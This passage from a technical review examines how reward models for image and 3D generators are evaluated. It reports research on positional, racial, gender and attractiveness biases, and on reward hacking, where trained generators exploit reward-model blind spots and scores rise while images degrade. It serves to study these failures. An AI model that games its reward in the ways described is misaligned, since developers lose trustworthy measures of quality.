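Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy of 76.4% could mean that it was right in both orders on 76.4% of pairs and wrong in both on the rest. It could also mean that it was right in both orders on only 52.8% of pairs and that the order decided its answer on the other 47.2%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, c can only range from 90.2% to 95.1%, which is much narrower. Reporting c next to a would show how often the order decided the answer, and it would require no further model runs because the evaluator has already run both orders.

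### More kinds of fault

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) presents FOCUS, a benchmark that covers a much wider range of errors than a test of positions. For the text-to-image part, the researchers chose 750 prompts and generated an image for each. A language model then wrote an instruction for adding a particular error, and an image editor carried it out. The errors include a shop sign that reads "COEFEE", a shadow that points towards the light and realistic people in a flat cartoon. Including a second part on written answers about images, FOCUS has more than 4,000 altered outputs and 40 kinds of error.

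Because the team edited an existing image, the two versions should be more alike than two images generated from scratch. Human reviewers checked every result, rejected errors that were too obvious or made no sense, and put edits that should not affect the score in a separate class.

The four judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5, all leading vision-language models from early 2026. In some settings they missed more than half of the errors, and they did worse on images than on written answers. They had particular trouble with scene arrangement and violations of physical laws. Letting the models reason for longer did not consistently help.

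Khan and colleagues found that the judge sometimes described the error in its explanation but gave a score that did not reflect it. A developer could address such cases by changing how the judge turns its findings into a score, without improving its vision.

Comparing two images directly worked better than scoring each one separately, but the gap depends partly on the counting rule and the scoring scale. A direct comparison counts as a miss when the judge does not choose the original alone, while separate scoring counts as a miss only when both images get the same score. A judge that scores in whole numbers may detect a small error and still give both images a 4. If the altered image scores higher than the original, the mistake is worse but does not count as a miss.

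### Changes that should make no difference

For the prompt "a photo of a doctor", an image of a Black doctor should score the same as an equally good image of a white doctor. Pairwise accuracy cannot test for this, because it is usually defined on pairs with a chosen and a rejected output. If an evaluator picked the winners at random, a model that always preferred white doctors would be about 50% accurate, and so would a model with no preference.

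The size of the score difference is more informative. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, measured how scores change with race and gender in three sets of matched images. One consists of faces, and the other two show people at work and in other settings. The team scored the images with PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP and VQAScore, which asks a vision-language model whether an image shows what the prompt describes. They rescaled each model's scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then fitted the regression

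s = β₀ + β₁ · race + β₂ · gender + β₃ · (race × gender) + error

for every prompt. The gender effect β₂ is the average score for women minus the average for men, so a value of 0.5 would be a gap of half a standard deviation.

In the paper's prompt-by-prompt results, occupations made up 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender effects, on average across the reward models. Images of men tended to score higher for jobs that mostly men do in the United States, and images of women for jobs that mostly women do. A model with this pattern could still have an overall win rate of 50% between men and women, so that rate would not show that it is neutral.

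On average, HPS and ImageReward ranked images of white people highest and images of Asian people lowest. They did so even for prompts with negative words such as "dishonest", so they were not simply associating white people with positive descriptions. VQAScore also ranked images of white people highest for positive prompts, but much lower for negative ones.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also used reward models to steer a generator. They started from images of people of different races, used prompts that did not mention race, and adjusted the generator's starting noise to raise the reward. Of the non-white people, 89.2% became white with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. When the team lowered the reward instead, most non-white people stayed non-white, so the generator's own tendencies are unlikely to explain the whole shift. The exact percentages are less certain because the team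 used CLIP to classify race.

Steering with PickScore also made images more sexualised. The share that a classifier flagged as not safe for work rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

The paper acknowledges that the matched images in the scoring test sometimes have unintended differences in earrings, facial hair or background. Averaging over many pairs cancels random differences, but not those that correlate with gender. If the women wear earrings more often, a preference for earrings will look like a preference for women.

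Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, controlled more of the image. They used an image editor to strengthen or weaken 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 photographs of celebrities. With four random strengths per attribute, this gave 16,000 images. They scored these with the caption "a photo of a face", which gives no reason to prefer one face to another.

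The scores of four of the five reward models trained on human preferences correlated most strongly with the edit for attractiveness. The correlation was 0.68 for HPS v2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. It was 0.30 for ImageReward, which correlated more strongly with three other attributes. Attractiveness was not among the top five attributes for CLIP or for an aesthetic scorer, neither of which was trained on these preference datasets.

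These edits may not isolate attractiveness either. The editor learned the attribute from labels on celebrity photographs, and if younger faces are labeled attractive more often, the edit may also make a face younger. PickScore's correlation with the youth edit was 0.56.

Human-labelled pairs would not reveal this bias, because people share it. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, telling them that a generator had made all the images, although half were real photographs. When comparing two real photographs, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge only image quality. The effect was larger when they ranked by aesthetic preference. A reward model with the same bias therefore agrees with annotators more often, which raises its accuracy.

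Evaluators can test a reward model's sensitivity to brightness or colour in the same way. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on images with random changes in brightness, contrast and saturation to make it less sensitive to them. Testing the model on altered pairs would show whether this training worked.

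### Penalties for extra detail

Someone who types "a cat on a chair" may be pleased with a picture that also has a patterned rug and afternoon light. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that reward models built on CLIP and on BLIP, a similar image-text model, wrongly penalise such additions. They explain this with an approximate formula for the CLIP score:

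CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √( I(t) · (I(v; t) + I(v|t)) ).

Here I(t) is the information in the prompt, I(v; t) is the information that the image and the prompt share, and I(v|t) is the extra information in the image. Adding detail to the image raises the denominator but doesn't change the numerator. If I(t) and I(v; t) are both 1, increasing the extra information from 1 to 3 lowers the score from 0.71 to 0.50. CLIP does not calculate these quantities, so the formula is only a possible explanation.

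To test the idea, the team had a language model add detail to 800 simple prompts. Six generators then made images from both versions of each prompt. In a separate test, the team compared detailed images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with images that users preferred in Pick-a-Pic.

| Model | Change in average score with detailed prompts, across six generators | Detailed image ranked above the Pick-a-Pic winner |
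|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.029 to −0.007 | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | −0.266 to −0.015 | 58.0% |
| HPS v2 | −0.003 to −0.001 | 71.6% |
| PickScore | −0.294 to −0.022 | 75.4% |
| Aesthetic scorer, without the prompt | +0.204 to +0.411 | 77.8% |

All four models that use the prompt gave the detailed images lower average scores, for every generator. The aesthetic scorer, which uses only the image, gave them higher averages. This fits the explanation, but most of the decreases are small. On the simple prompts, PickScore's average was 1.16 points higher for the generator SDXL than for the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. Added detail lowered SDXL's average by only 0.06 points.

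The second test gives less support to the claim. HPS v2 and PickScore ranked the detailed image higher in more than 70% of pairs. However, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is much newer than the generators behind Pick-a-Pic, so its images probably had advantages besides detail. Together, the two tests suggest a mild penalty that a better generator can easily outweigh.

Ba and colleagues assumed that the detailed image in each pair was better and did not ask people to vote. Experts checked a sample of 1,000 detailed images and found that 95% met the team's requirements, but people may not prefer an image just because it meets them. The assumption is clearly wrong for some prompts, such as the paper's prompt for a "single green triangle, minimalist geometric element", where extra scenery would spoil the image. The team's new reward models ranked the detailed image first in 100% of pairs. The team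 trained these models on data labelled by the same assumption, so this result is weak evidence that they match human taste.

### Altered pairs and human-labelled pairs

Reward models can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other:

| Judge | Tang and colleagues' altered pairs | Multimodal RewardBench 2, text-to-image |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 50.9% | 57.6% |
| HPSv3 | 65.2% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 70.5% |
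| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 70.5% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same accuracy on the human-labelled pairs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro makes fewer than half as many errors about positions. PickScore does no better than chance on positions, although its accuracy on GenAI-Bench-Verified is 79.2%. If the correct choice depended on positions in 5% of a test set's pairs, raising PickScore's accuracy on those pairs from 51% to 96% would add about two percentage points to its overall accuracy.

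The altered pairs are easier in one respect, because the answer depends on a stated fact. On human-labelled pairs, a judge also has to match people's taste, and people disagree. A gap between the two columns therefore does not measure how much better a judge is at judging positions than at judging other things.

A high detection rate also does not guarantee that a fault will change the ranking of natural outputs, because any fall in the score counts as a detection, however small. In the earlier example with camera angles, a detection test would count the lower score for the two-faced corgi's back view as a success, although that corgi still beat the correct one. Evaluators could also report the average fall divided by the standard deviation of scores among ordinary outputs for the same prompt. If this value is well below one, other differences between outputs will often outweigh the penalty.

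Detection rates also do not show how often a fault occurs. Suppose a reward model misses 60% of misspelt signs and 20% of wrong positions. If misspelt signs appear in 1% of a generator's images and wrong positions in 20%, the model misses a misspelt sign in 0.6% of images and a wrong position in 4%, so more wrong positions go undetected even though the model is better at detecting them. A developer can estimate these frequencies from a sample of the generator's images, but they may change once training starts. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that generators trained on widely used reward models persistently produce malformed structures that those models fail to penalise.

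## Training generators against reward models

Training a generator against a reward model shifts the generator's outputs towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs it overrates. If the reward model overrates corgis with two faces, training makes them more common, and more comparisons depend on a fault that the reward model misjudges. A fixed test set does not reflect this change because its faults stay the same. In the 1,000-pair example, a shift towards the weak categories lowered accuracy from 86.0% to 64.6%, although the reward model stayed the same.

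### How training magnifies a small error

If the generator could reach the exact optimum of the usual training objective, in which β is the weight of the KL penalty, it would produce each output x with probability

p(x) = p₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

where p₀ is the original probability, r is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A smaller β allows larger changes.

Suppose 10% of the corgis a generator draws have two faces, and the reward model scores them 0.5 higher than the rest, which all get the same score. At β = 0.25, training multiplies the odds of a second face by e², or about 7.4, and the share of two-faced corgis rises to 45%. At β = 0.1, the factor is e⁵, or about 148, and the share rises to 94%.

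Now take random pairs of these corgis and compare the reward model with human judgement. It gets every pair wrong in which exactly one corgi has two faces. Suppose small differences in score let it rank 85% of the other pairs correctly:

| Training | Corgis with two faces | Pairs decided by the second face | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 18% | 70% |
| β = 0.25 | 45% | 50% | 43% |
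| β = 0.1 | 94% | 11% | 76% |

Accuracy falls and then recovers because, in the last row, both corgis in most pairs are faulty, so the fault rarely decides the winner. A developer who measured accuracy only on the final generator's outputs would get a higher figure than before training, even though the generator now nearly always draws two faces.

Best-of-N selection has a milder version of this problem. If 10% of generated corgis have two faces, the chance that at least one of 16 candidates has the fault is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, and whenever one does, the reward model will choose a faulty candidate. If only one corgi in 10,000 has the fault, best-of-16 will choose a faulty one about 0.16% of the time, whereas training at β = 0.05 would raise the share of faulty corgis from 0.01% to 69%. Training can therefore put a fault in most outputs even if it was too rare to appear in a test set or to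 matter for best-of-N.

Real training runs stop before reaching this optimum, and images differ in more than one respect. The formula still shows the direction of the change and why a small, consistent error has a larger effect than its size suggests.

### Distorted objects under four rewards

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports training Janus-Pro, an image generator unrelated to the Janus problem, for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards. The first, HPS, is a human-preference model. The second, GDino, uses an object detector to check whether the requested objects are present. The third, ORM, is a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. The fourth combines HPS with GDino.

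Each reward mostly improved scores of its own kind. Training with HPS raised HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered prompt-matching scores and made the images oversaturated. The HPS charts for the smaller version of Janus-Pro stop at step 1,200 because scores collapsed soon afterwards. GDino and ORM led to simpler scenes centred on the requested objects, with lower aesthetic scores.

All four rewards left distorted objects in the images, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, the team collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, each with one clean image and one containing such an artefact. A tie earns half a point:

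| Reward model | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Aesthetic scorer | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS did no better than chance. GDino and ORM usually gave the clean image the same score as the other one. An object detector that recognises a bird and a pair of scissors may score the image highly even if the scissors have three blades.

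The paper describes this as a blind spot shared by current rewards, which is a stronger claim than the table supports. ImageReward ranked the clean image higher in about two thirds of pairs, and UnifiedReward did so in 86 of the 110 pairs that it didn't tie. The team didn't train a generator with either alone, so it is unclear whether they would have reduced the artefacts.

The team added a reward of its own, ArtifactReward, which is computed by asking the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". An automatic procedure rewrites the question, using examples that the model got wrong, and keeps the versions that best separate clean images from faulty ones. The procedure needed only about 200 labelled images and leaves the model unchanged. The 80% accuracy may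 be optimistic, since the team tuned the question on images of the same kind.

Adding ArtifactReward to each reward made the images more realistic, according to GPT-4o. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro on WISE's world-knowledge prompts:

| Reward used in training | Match to the prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
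| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| GDino | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| GDino + ArtifactReward | 0.447 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.467 | 0.636 | 0.584 |
| HPS + GDino | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS + GDino + ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Training with HPS alone improved aesthetic quality but reduced realism and prompt alignment. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism above its level before training, but removed most of the aesthetic gain.

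The results suggest that ordinary rewards fail to remove artefacts, since ArtifactReward's score did not rise meaningfully during training with the other rewards. They don't show that ordinary rewards always make images less realistic. On the 1-billion-parameter version, realism rose from 0.355 to between 0.410 and 0.481 without ArtifactReward.

### Better colours, worse counting

*Pref-GRPO* breaks down the effects of training by skill. The team trained the generator FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with several rewards, including HPS v2, UnifiedReward and a model that compares pairs of images. The scores below come from T2I-CompBench, a separate benchmark:

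| Skill | Before training | HPS v2 | UnifiedReward | Pairwise judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 77.3 | 78.2 | 78.3 | 80.3 |
| Shape | 48.3 | 51.6 | 55.1 | 56.0 |
| Texture | 62.7 | 66.1 | 67.4 | 69.1 |
| Position, 2D | 28.0 | 22.1 | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| Position, 3D | 40.0 | 33.8 | 40.0 | 44.0 |
| Number of objects | 61.9 | 56.3 | 62.5 | 65.9 |

After training with HPS v2, the generator was better at colours, shapes and textures but worse at positions and numbers. This fits the altered-pair results, in which the closely related HPS v2.1 could not distinguish right positions from wrong ones. If a reward does not depend on positions, training does nothing to preserve them as it changes the rest of the image.

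The counting score also fell on a second benchmark, GenEval, from 71.6 to 62.8, but the position score rose from 18.5 to 21.0. That rise could be chance. The position scores move in steps of a quarter of a point, which suggests 400 images and a standard error of about two points for each score. The drop in counting is therefore better established than the drop in position scores on the first benchmark.

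Other reward models did not detect the damage. After training with HPS v2, the generator's average PickScore, ImageReward and aesthetic scores all rose slightly. But its score on UniGenBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether images meet specific requirements of each prompt, fell from 61.3 to 58.8. Gemini agreed with the majority of five annotators on 83% of 400 such judgements.

Adding CLIP to HPS v2 restored most of the lost skills to roughly their original level, but some oversaturation remained. As with HPS and GDino, the second reward reduced the first one's side effects without eliminating them.

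### Small score differences and normalisation

The same team blames part of the problem on how training uses the scores. In GRPO, a common training method, the generator makes a group of images for each prompt. The advantage of image i, which determines how strongly training pushes the generator towards or away from it, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Dividing by the standard deviation puts all groups on the same scale. Four images with rewards of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 give the same advantages. Training therefore responds as strongly to a difference of 0.003 as to one of 0.9, even if the smaller difference reflects only noise or a slight bias towards saturated colours.

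The paper calls this an "illusory advantage". It reports that HPS v2's scores within a group were closer together than UnifiedReward's, and that images deteriorated sooner when the generator was trained against HPS v2. Their quality collapsed around step 160 while the reward kept rising. Training against UnifiedReward gradually made the images unnaturally dark.

Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. FLUX.1-dev scored 69.5 on UniGenBench after training with win rates, against 63.6 after training with UnifiedReward's scores. Training with win rates also did not produce the dark or oversaturated style.

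This explanation is incomplete, because win rates don't stop training from responding strongly to trivial differences. If the judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which again normalise to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, no matter how similar the images are.

Win rates limit the influence of outliers. In a group of eight, an image that scores slightly above seven nearly equal ones gets an advantage of about 2.65 from raw scores, whereas the highest possible advantage from win rates is 1.53 if the ranking is consistent. This matters if a reward model occasionally gives an oversaturated image an unusually high score.

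The team converted UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates to test how much the change of method contributes. This greatly reduced the darkening, so win rates seem to help with visual drift. But the UniGenBench score rose only from 63.6 to 64.3, so most of the 5.8-point gain in following prompts came from switching to the pairwise judge.

In another experiment, the team reversed a random 10% of the pairwise judge's decisions during training. If the judge had been 75% accurate, this would have lowered its accuracy to 70%. The generator's UniGenBench score fell by only 1.5 points, to 67.9, and remained above that of every generator trained on scores. Random errors partly cancel out, unlike a consistent preference for dark images, which pushes every update in the same direction.

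### Similar accuracy, different tastes

Two reward models can agree with people about equally often and still train a generator towards different styles. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan et al., 2025) studied this with inpainting, in which a generator fills in a missing part of an image. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen et al., 2026) extended the work.

One inpainting study used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the generator on pairs of outputs without scoring new ones as it learns. For each masked image and prompt, a generator made 16 candidates. A reward model chose the best and the worst, and the generator learned to favour the better one. The study used nine reward models and two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill.

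They also had volunteers compare 500 pairs of inpainted images, and measured how often each reward model agreed with them. The table sets this agreement beside the quality of the trained generators, as scored by GPT-4 out of 100 on the benchmark BrushBench:

| Reward model | Agreement with people | BrushNet after training | FLUX.1 Fill after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.4 | 83.9 |
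| HPS v2 | 82% | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| PickScore | 80% | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| Aesthetic scorer | 80% | 81.6 | 84.0 |
| ImageReward | 77% | 80.3 | 84.2 |

HPS v2 agreed with people most often but improved BrushNet least. It improved FLUX.1 Fill most, though the differences there are small. Each agreement rate has a standard error of almost two percentage points, so the four reward models are hard to rank by accuracy. GPT-4's judgments are also an imperfect substitute for human ones, as they matched the volunteers' on 86% of pairs.

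The difference between HPS v2 and PickScore lay partly in style. GPT-4 rated the images from each trained generator for brightness, complexity of composition and vividness of colour:

| Generator | Reward model | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPS v2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPS v2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
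| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

BrushNet already makes vivid images, and training it against HPS v2 pushed them towards glaring light and crowded detail. The same bias improved FLUX.1 Fill's images because they were plainer to begin with. The harm done by a reward model's bias therefore also depends on the generator.

Yuan and colleagues attribute these preferences to the training data. They took 1,000 pairs from the dataset used to train HPS v2 and 1,000 from Pick-a-Pic, used to train PickScore, and had GPT-4 rate every image. In the HPS v2 dataset, the preferred images scored higher by 1.4 points for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In Pick-a-Pic, the differences were 0.0, 0.2 and −0.2.

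This explains why HPS v2 gives higher scores to bright, vivid images, but not the paper's claim that PickScore favors dim ones, since people's choices in Pick-a-Pic were almost neutral. PickScore may just lack HPS v2's bias. But training BrushNet with PickScore lowered BrushNet's average HPS v2 score slightly below its original level, which suggests that PickScore did push the images somewhat in the opposite direction.

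More training data made the bias worse. Shen and colleagues used HPS v2 to choose the training pairs, and increased first the number of candidates and then the number of training examples. Scores from HPS v2, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic scorer went up, but the scores given by GPT-4 fell markedly in the later stages. Adding candidates also makes selection more extreme, so the best of 16 is more likely than the best of four to be an image that HPS v2 greatly overrates.

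### Combining reward models

To remedy this, the inpainting team ranked the candidates with all nine reward models and averaged the ranks. BrushNet trained this way was rated between its HPS v2 and PickScore versions on brightness, composition and colour. Its GPT-4 score was 82.2, close to the PickScore version's. FLUX.1 Fill trained the same way scored 84.6, close to its HPS v2 version. Either result would be good for a developer who doesn't know which reward model suits a generator.

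Averaging the scores of several reward models cancels biases that point in opposite directions, but not biases that all the models share. If one model adds 0.3 for bright images and another subtracts 0.3, their average is neutral. If all nine models add 0.3, the average also adds 0.3.

Yuan and colleagues concluded that reward hacking still affected the averaged version, so they changed the training loss. The ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the winner and the loser widens. The new loss sets a target for the gap, based on how many other candidates each image beats, and penalises the generator for exceeding it. The change raised the GPT-4 score from 83.1 to 83.7 for BrushNet and from 87.6 to 88.5 for FLUX.1 Fill, with training settings tuned for the ensemble.

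The improvement on BrushNet is within the variation between repeated GPT-4 evaluations. Dropping VQAScore, the weakest of the nine models, from the original average worked about as well, with results of 83.7 and 89.0. The paper notes that the new loss amplified biases shared by the reward models. The team offset these biases by giving more weight to CLIP and another general image-text model.

Another way to deal with shared biases is to check separately for known faults. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* combines a preference reward trained on about 5 million votes with checks for missing and unwanted content. As with ArtifactReward, a fault that barely affects the preference score gets its own term in the reward, but only if someone has thought to check for it.

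### Training 3D objects

For 3D objects, the reward also depends on which views the model receives. In *DreamCS*, Zou, Xia and colleagues (2025) argue that rewards based on rendered images can favour objects that look right from some directions but are badly formed from others. They show flawed objects that ImageReward scores highly, and they show that DreamFusion, guided by Reward3D, produced an object with a second face. These are chosen examples, so they show that the failure happens but not how often.

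The alternative, RewardCS, scores a mesh, the network of triangles that forms an object's surface. The input contains the whole shape, including any second face at the back that a set of chosen views might leave out.

To train the reward model, the team collected more than 30,000 meshes with prompts and scores. About 20,000 came from existing 3D collections. The rest were unfinished objects from text-to-3D optimisation, included because the reward model would have to score such shapes while the generator trained. A language model that takes meshes as input rated each one from 0 to 5, and human raters corrected the ratings, which tended to be too high. Meshes rated 4.0 or more counted as good, and those rated 3.5 or less counted as bad.

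The good and bad meshes don't come in pairs for the same prompt, so the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't apply. RewardCS instead learns to predict the ratings and to separate the two groups in its internal representation. It measures their separation with the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence,

D(p, q) = −log [ (∫ p q)² / (∫ p² · ∫ q²) ],

where p and q are the distributions of good and bad meshes. The value is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. Training rewards a larger value.

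Zou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training on unpaired good and bad meshes becomes equivalent to training on pairs as the data grow. With finite data, if most bad meshes are unfinished objects and most good ones come from existing collections, the model can separate the groups by recognising where a mesh came from. It might then be poor at choosing between two finished meshes of a corgi, a risk that pairs would avoid.

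The paper reports that RewardCS guidance improves the geometry produced by DreamFusion, MVDream and Magic3D, and that combining it with image-based rewards brings further gains. These results are reasonable support for using both. A reward model that uses only the mesh's shape could still miss a second face that appears only in the colours.

*Preference Score Distillation* (Leng, Tu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the image-based reward models but changes how the optimiser uses them. Reward models learn from clean images, but text-to-3D optimisation works with noisy ones, so following the reward model's gradient directly can add visual artefacts. The method adds different noise to two copies of a render of the object, and the image model estimates a clean picture from each. The reward model picks the better estimate, and the optimiser moves the object towards it.

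The method also adjusts the negative prompt, which specifies what the image model should avoid, in whatever direction raises the reward. When the team made these adjustments larger for one prompt, the reward rose further but the object looked worse. The team calls this reward hacking, and the rising reward supports that interpretation. That evidence is missing for the collapsed objects in the 3DGen-Bench trial.

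Their comparison with DreamReward shows how little some scores reveal about following the prompt. Both methods optimised MVDream's objects for 200 prompts using Reward3D:

| Evaluator | DreamReward | Preference Score Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| PickScore | 21.40 | 21.49 |
| Aesthetic scorer | 6.15 | 6.25 |
| Questions about the prompt | 74.4 | 90.6 |

The two methods have almost the same first three scores but differ by 16 points on the last, which comes from a vision-language model that answers questions about whether the object matches its prompt. ImageReward is a particularly weak check here because Reward3D is a modified version of it, so the two probably overrate many of the same objects. Both methods used the same reward model, so the outcome depends on more than the reward model's accuracy.

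### How well accuracy predicts the results of training

The strongest evidence for pairwise accuracy as a test of reward models comes from language models. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark predicts its best-of-N results well. This makes sense, because choosing the best of several fixed answers is close to what the benchmark tests. They also found that high accuracy does not guarantee good results in reinforcement learning, where the language model's answers change as it learns.

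Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) report in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* a positive but weak relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. The inpainting experiments found a similar pattern for images. HPS v2 and PickScore were two percentage points apart in agreement with people, yet the BrushNet models trained with them differed by 2.8 points in GPT-4's scores. That comparison included only four reward models, so it can't show how strong the relationship is for images in general.

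Accuracy is still useful for ruling out reward models. HPS got 53% on the artefact pairs, and training with it did not remove artefacts. ArtifactReward got 80%, and adding it made images more realistic. In this case, accuracy on a relevant category predicted the effect of training, but pooled accuracy on ordinary preference pairs would have given little indication of it.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, another study of language models, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training can be very slow if the reward model gives the generator's typical outputs nearly equal scores, even when it ranks all of them correctly. For example, two reward models may rank the same answers identically, but one's scores range from −1 to 1 and the other's from −0.01 to 0.01. Both have the same accuracy, but with the same training settings and no normalisation, the second reward's push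 on the generator is 100 times weaker.

GRPO's normalisation removes that difference in strength but creates a risk of illusory advantage, because noise in closely spaced scores then counts as much as real differences in quality. The spread of scores also depends on the generator. A reward model may clearly separate a weak generator's outputs but give nearly equal scores to a strong generator's outputs.

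For images, the experiment that converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates comes closest to testing this. The conversion kept the order of the images in every group, so the reward model's pairwise accuracy was the same in both runs. Changing only the spacing of the rewards greatly reduced the darkening.

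## Measures that report accuracy by category

For the artefact pairs, accuracy on one relevant category predicted what training would do. Developers rarely know in advance which category will matter, and two lists of 20 accuracies are hard to compare, so most evaluators reduce each list to one or two numbers. On the 1,000-pair example, reasonable ways of doing this give figures from 45% to 86%.

### Averages and the lowest category

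Pooled accuracy, the macro average and reweighted accuracy are all weighted averages of the category accuracies a_c and differ only in the weights. In the table, n_c is the number of pairs in category c, k_c is the number of those pairs that the model ranks correctly, n is the total number of pairs, K is the number of categories, and u_c is the share of pairs that a developer expects to come from category c when the model is in use.

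| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category accuracy | k_c / n_c | How often is the model right on this kind of pair? | 95%, 88%, 45% and 50% |
| Pooled accuracy | Σ (n_c/n) a_c | How often is it right on this test set? | 86.0% |
| Macro average | (1/K) Σ a_c | How well does it do if every category matters equally? | 69.5% |
| Reweighted accuracy | Σ u_c a_c | How often will it be right in a particular use? | 64.6% for the animal studio |
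| Worst-category accuracy | min a_c | How weak is its weakest category? | 45% |

The macro average gives each view equal weight, so the 600 front pairs together count no more than the 50 top pairs. Each top pair therefore counts 12 times as much as each front pair, which makes sense only if a fault seen from above matters as much as one seen from the front.

Categories can also group pairs by who labelled them. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) tested a small language model trained on human preferences. For each test pair, they calculated a margin, the log-probability the model gave to the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. They averaged these margins once with every comparison counting equally and once with every annotator education group counting equally. In both datasets, the groups with few comparisons tended to fall below both averages, and the average over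 comparisons gave these groups the least weight.

This shows the same masking effect in real data, but the evidence is limited. The result is a chart without stated values, and each dataset contributed only 425 test examples, so the smallest groups probably had very few. The result also measures margin rather than accuracy, and two groups with the same share of correctly ranked pairs could have quite different margins.

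*Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) reports accuracy by task category for three reward models that score videos of robots on how well the robot does a task. Human evaluators scored each video from 0 to 100, and a model ranked a pair correctly if it gave the higher total reward to the video with the higher human score. Accuracy was 72–77% on picking up and placing objects, in the low to mid 60s on reorienting objects and pouring, and 52–62% on tool use.

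The paper's overall accuracy weights each task by its number of pairs, so a test set of mostly pick-and-place videos would hide the near-chance results on tools. Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to training data with few failures. In one video, a robot lifts a lid and knocks it into a bowl the robot was told to avoid, and all three models keep raising the reward. Showing one of the models videos of failed attempts improved its accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. Adding frame-by-frame rewards for a failed attempt improved accuracy by about 10% on the hardest tasks. The examples seem to come from the same tasks as the test, so the gain on new tasks could be smaller. Pairs of tool-use videos may also be harder for people to compare, which would lower accuracy for a reason unrelated to training data.

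Reweighted accuracy requires an estimate of how often each category of pair occurs in use. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* defines accuracy relative to a distribution of output pairs. A developer can estimate the weights by sampling outputs from the generator, sorting them into the test set's categories and using each category's share as its weight. The weights need updating as training changes the outputs. If outputs within a category also change, reweighting isn't enough, and the developer needs new labels.

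### Does the weakest category predict the results of training?

Worst-category accuracy appeals to developers because training may exploit whatever the reward model scores inaccurately. Frick, Li and colleagues tested this idea on nine text reward models in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and they used its scores to build training pairs. They trained a copy of the same language model on each set of pairs, then collected 12,190 votes on the copies through Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them.

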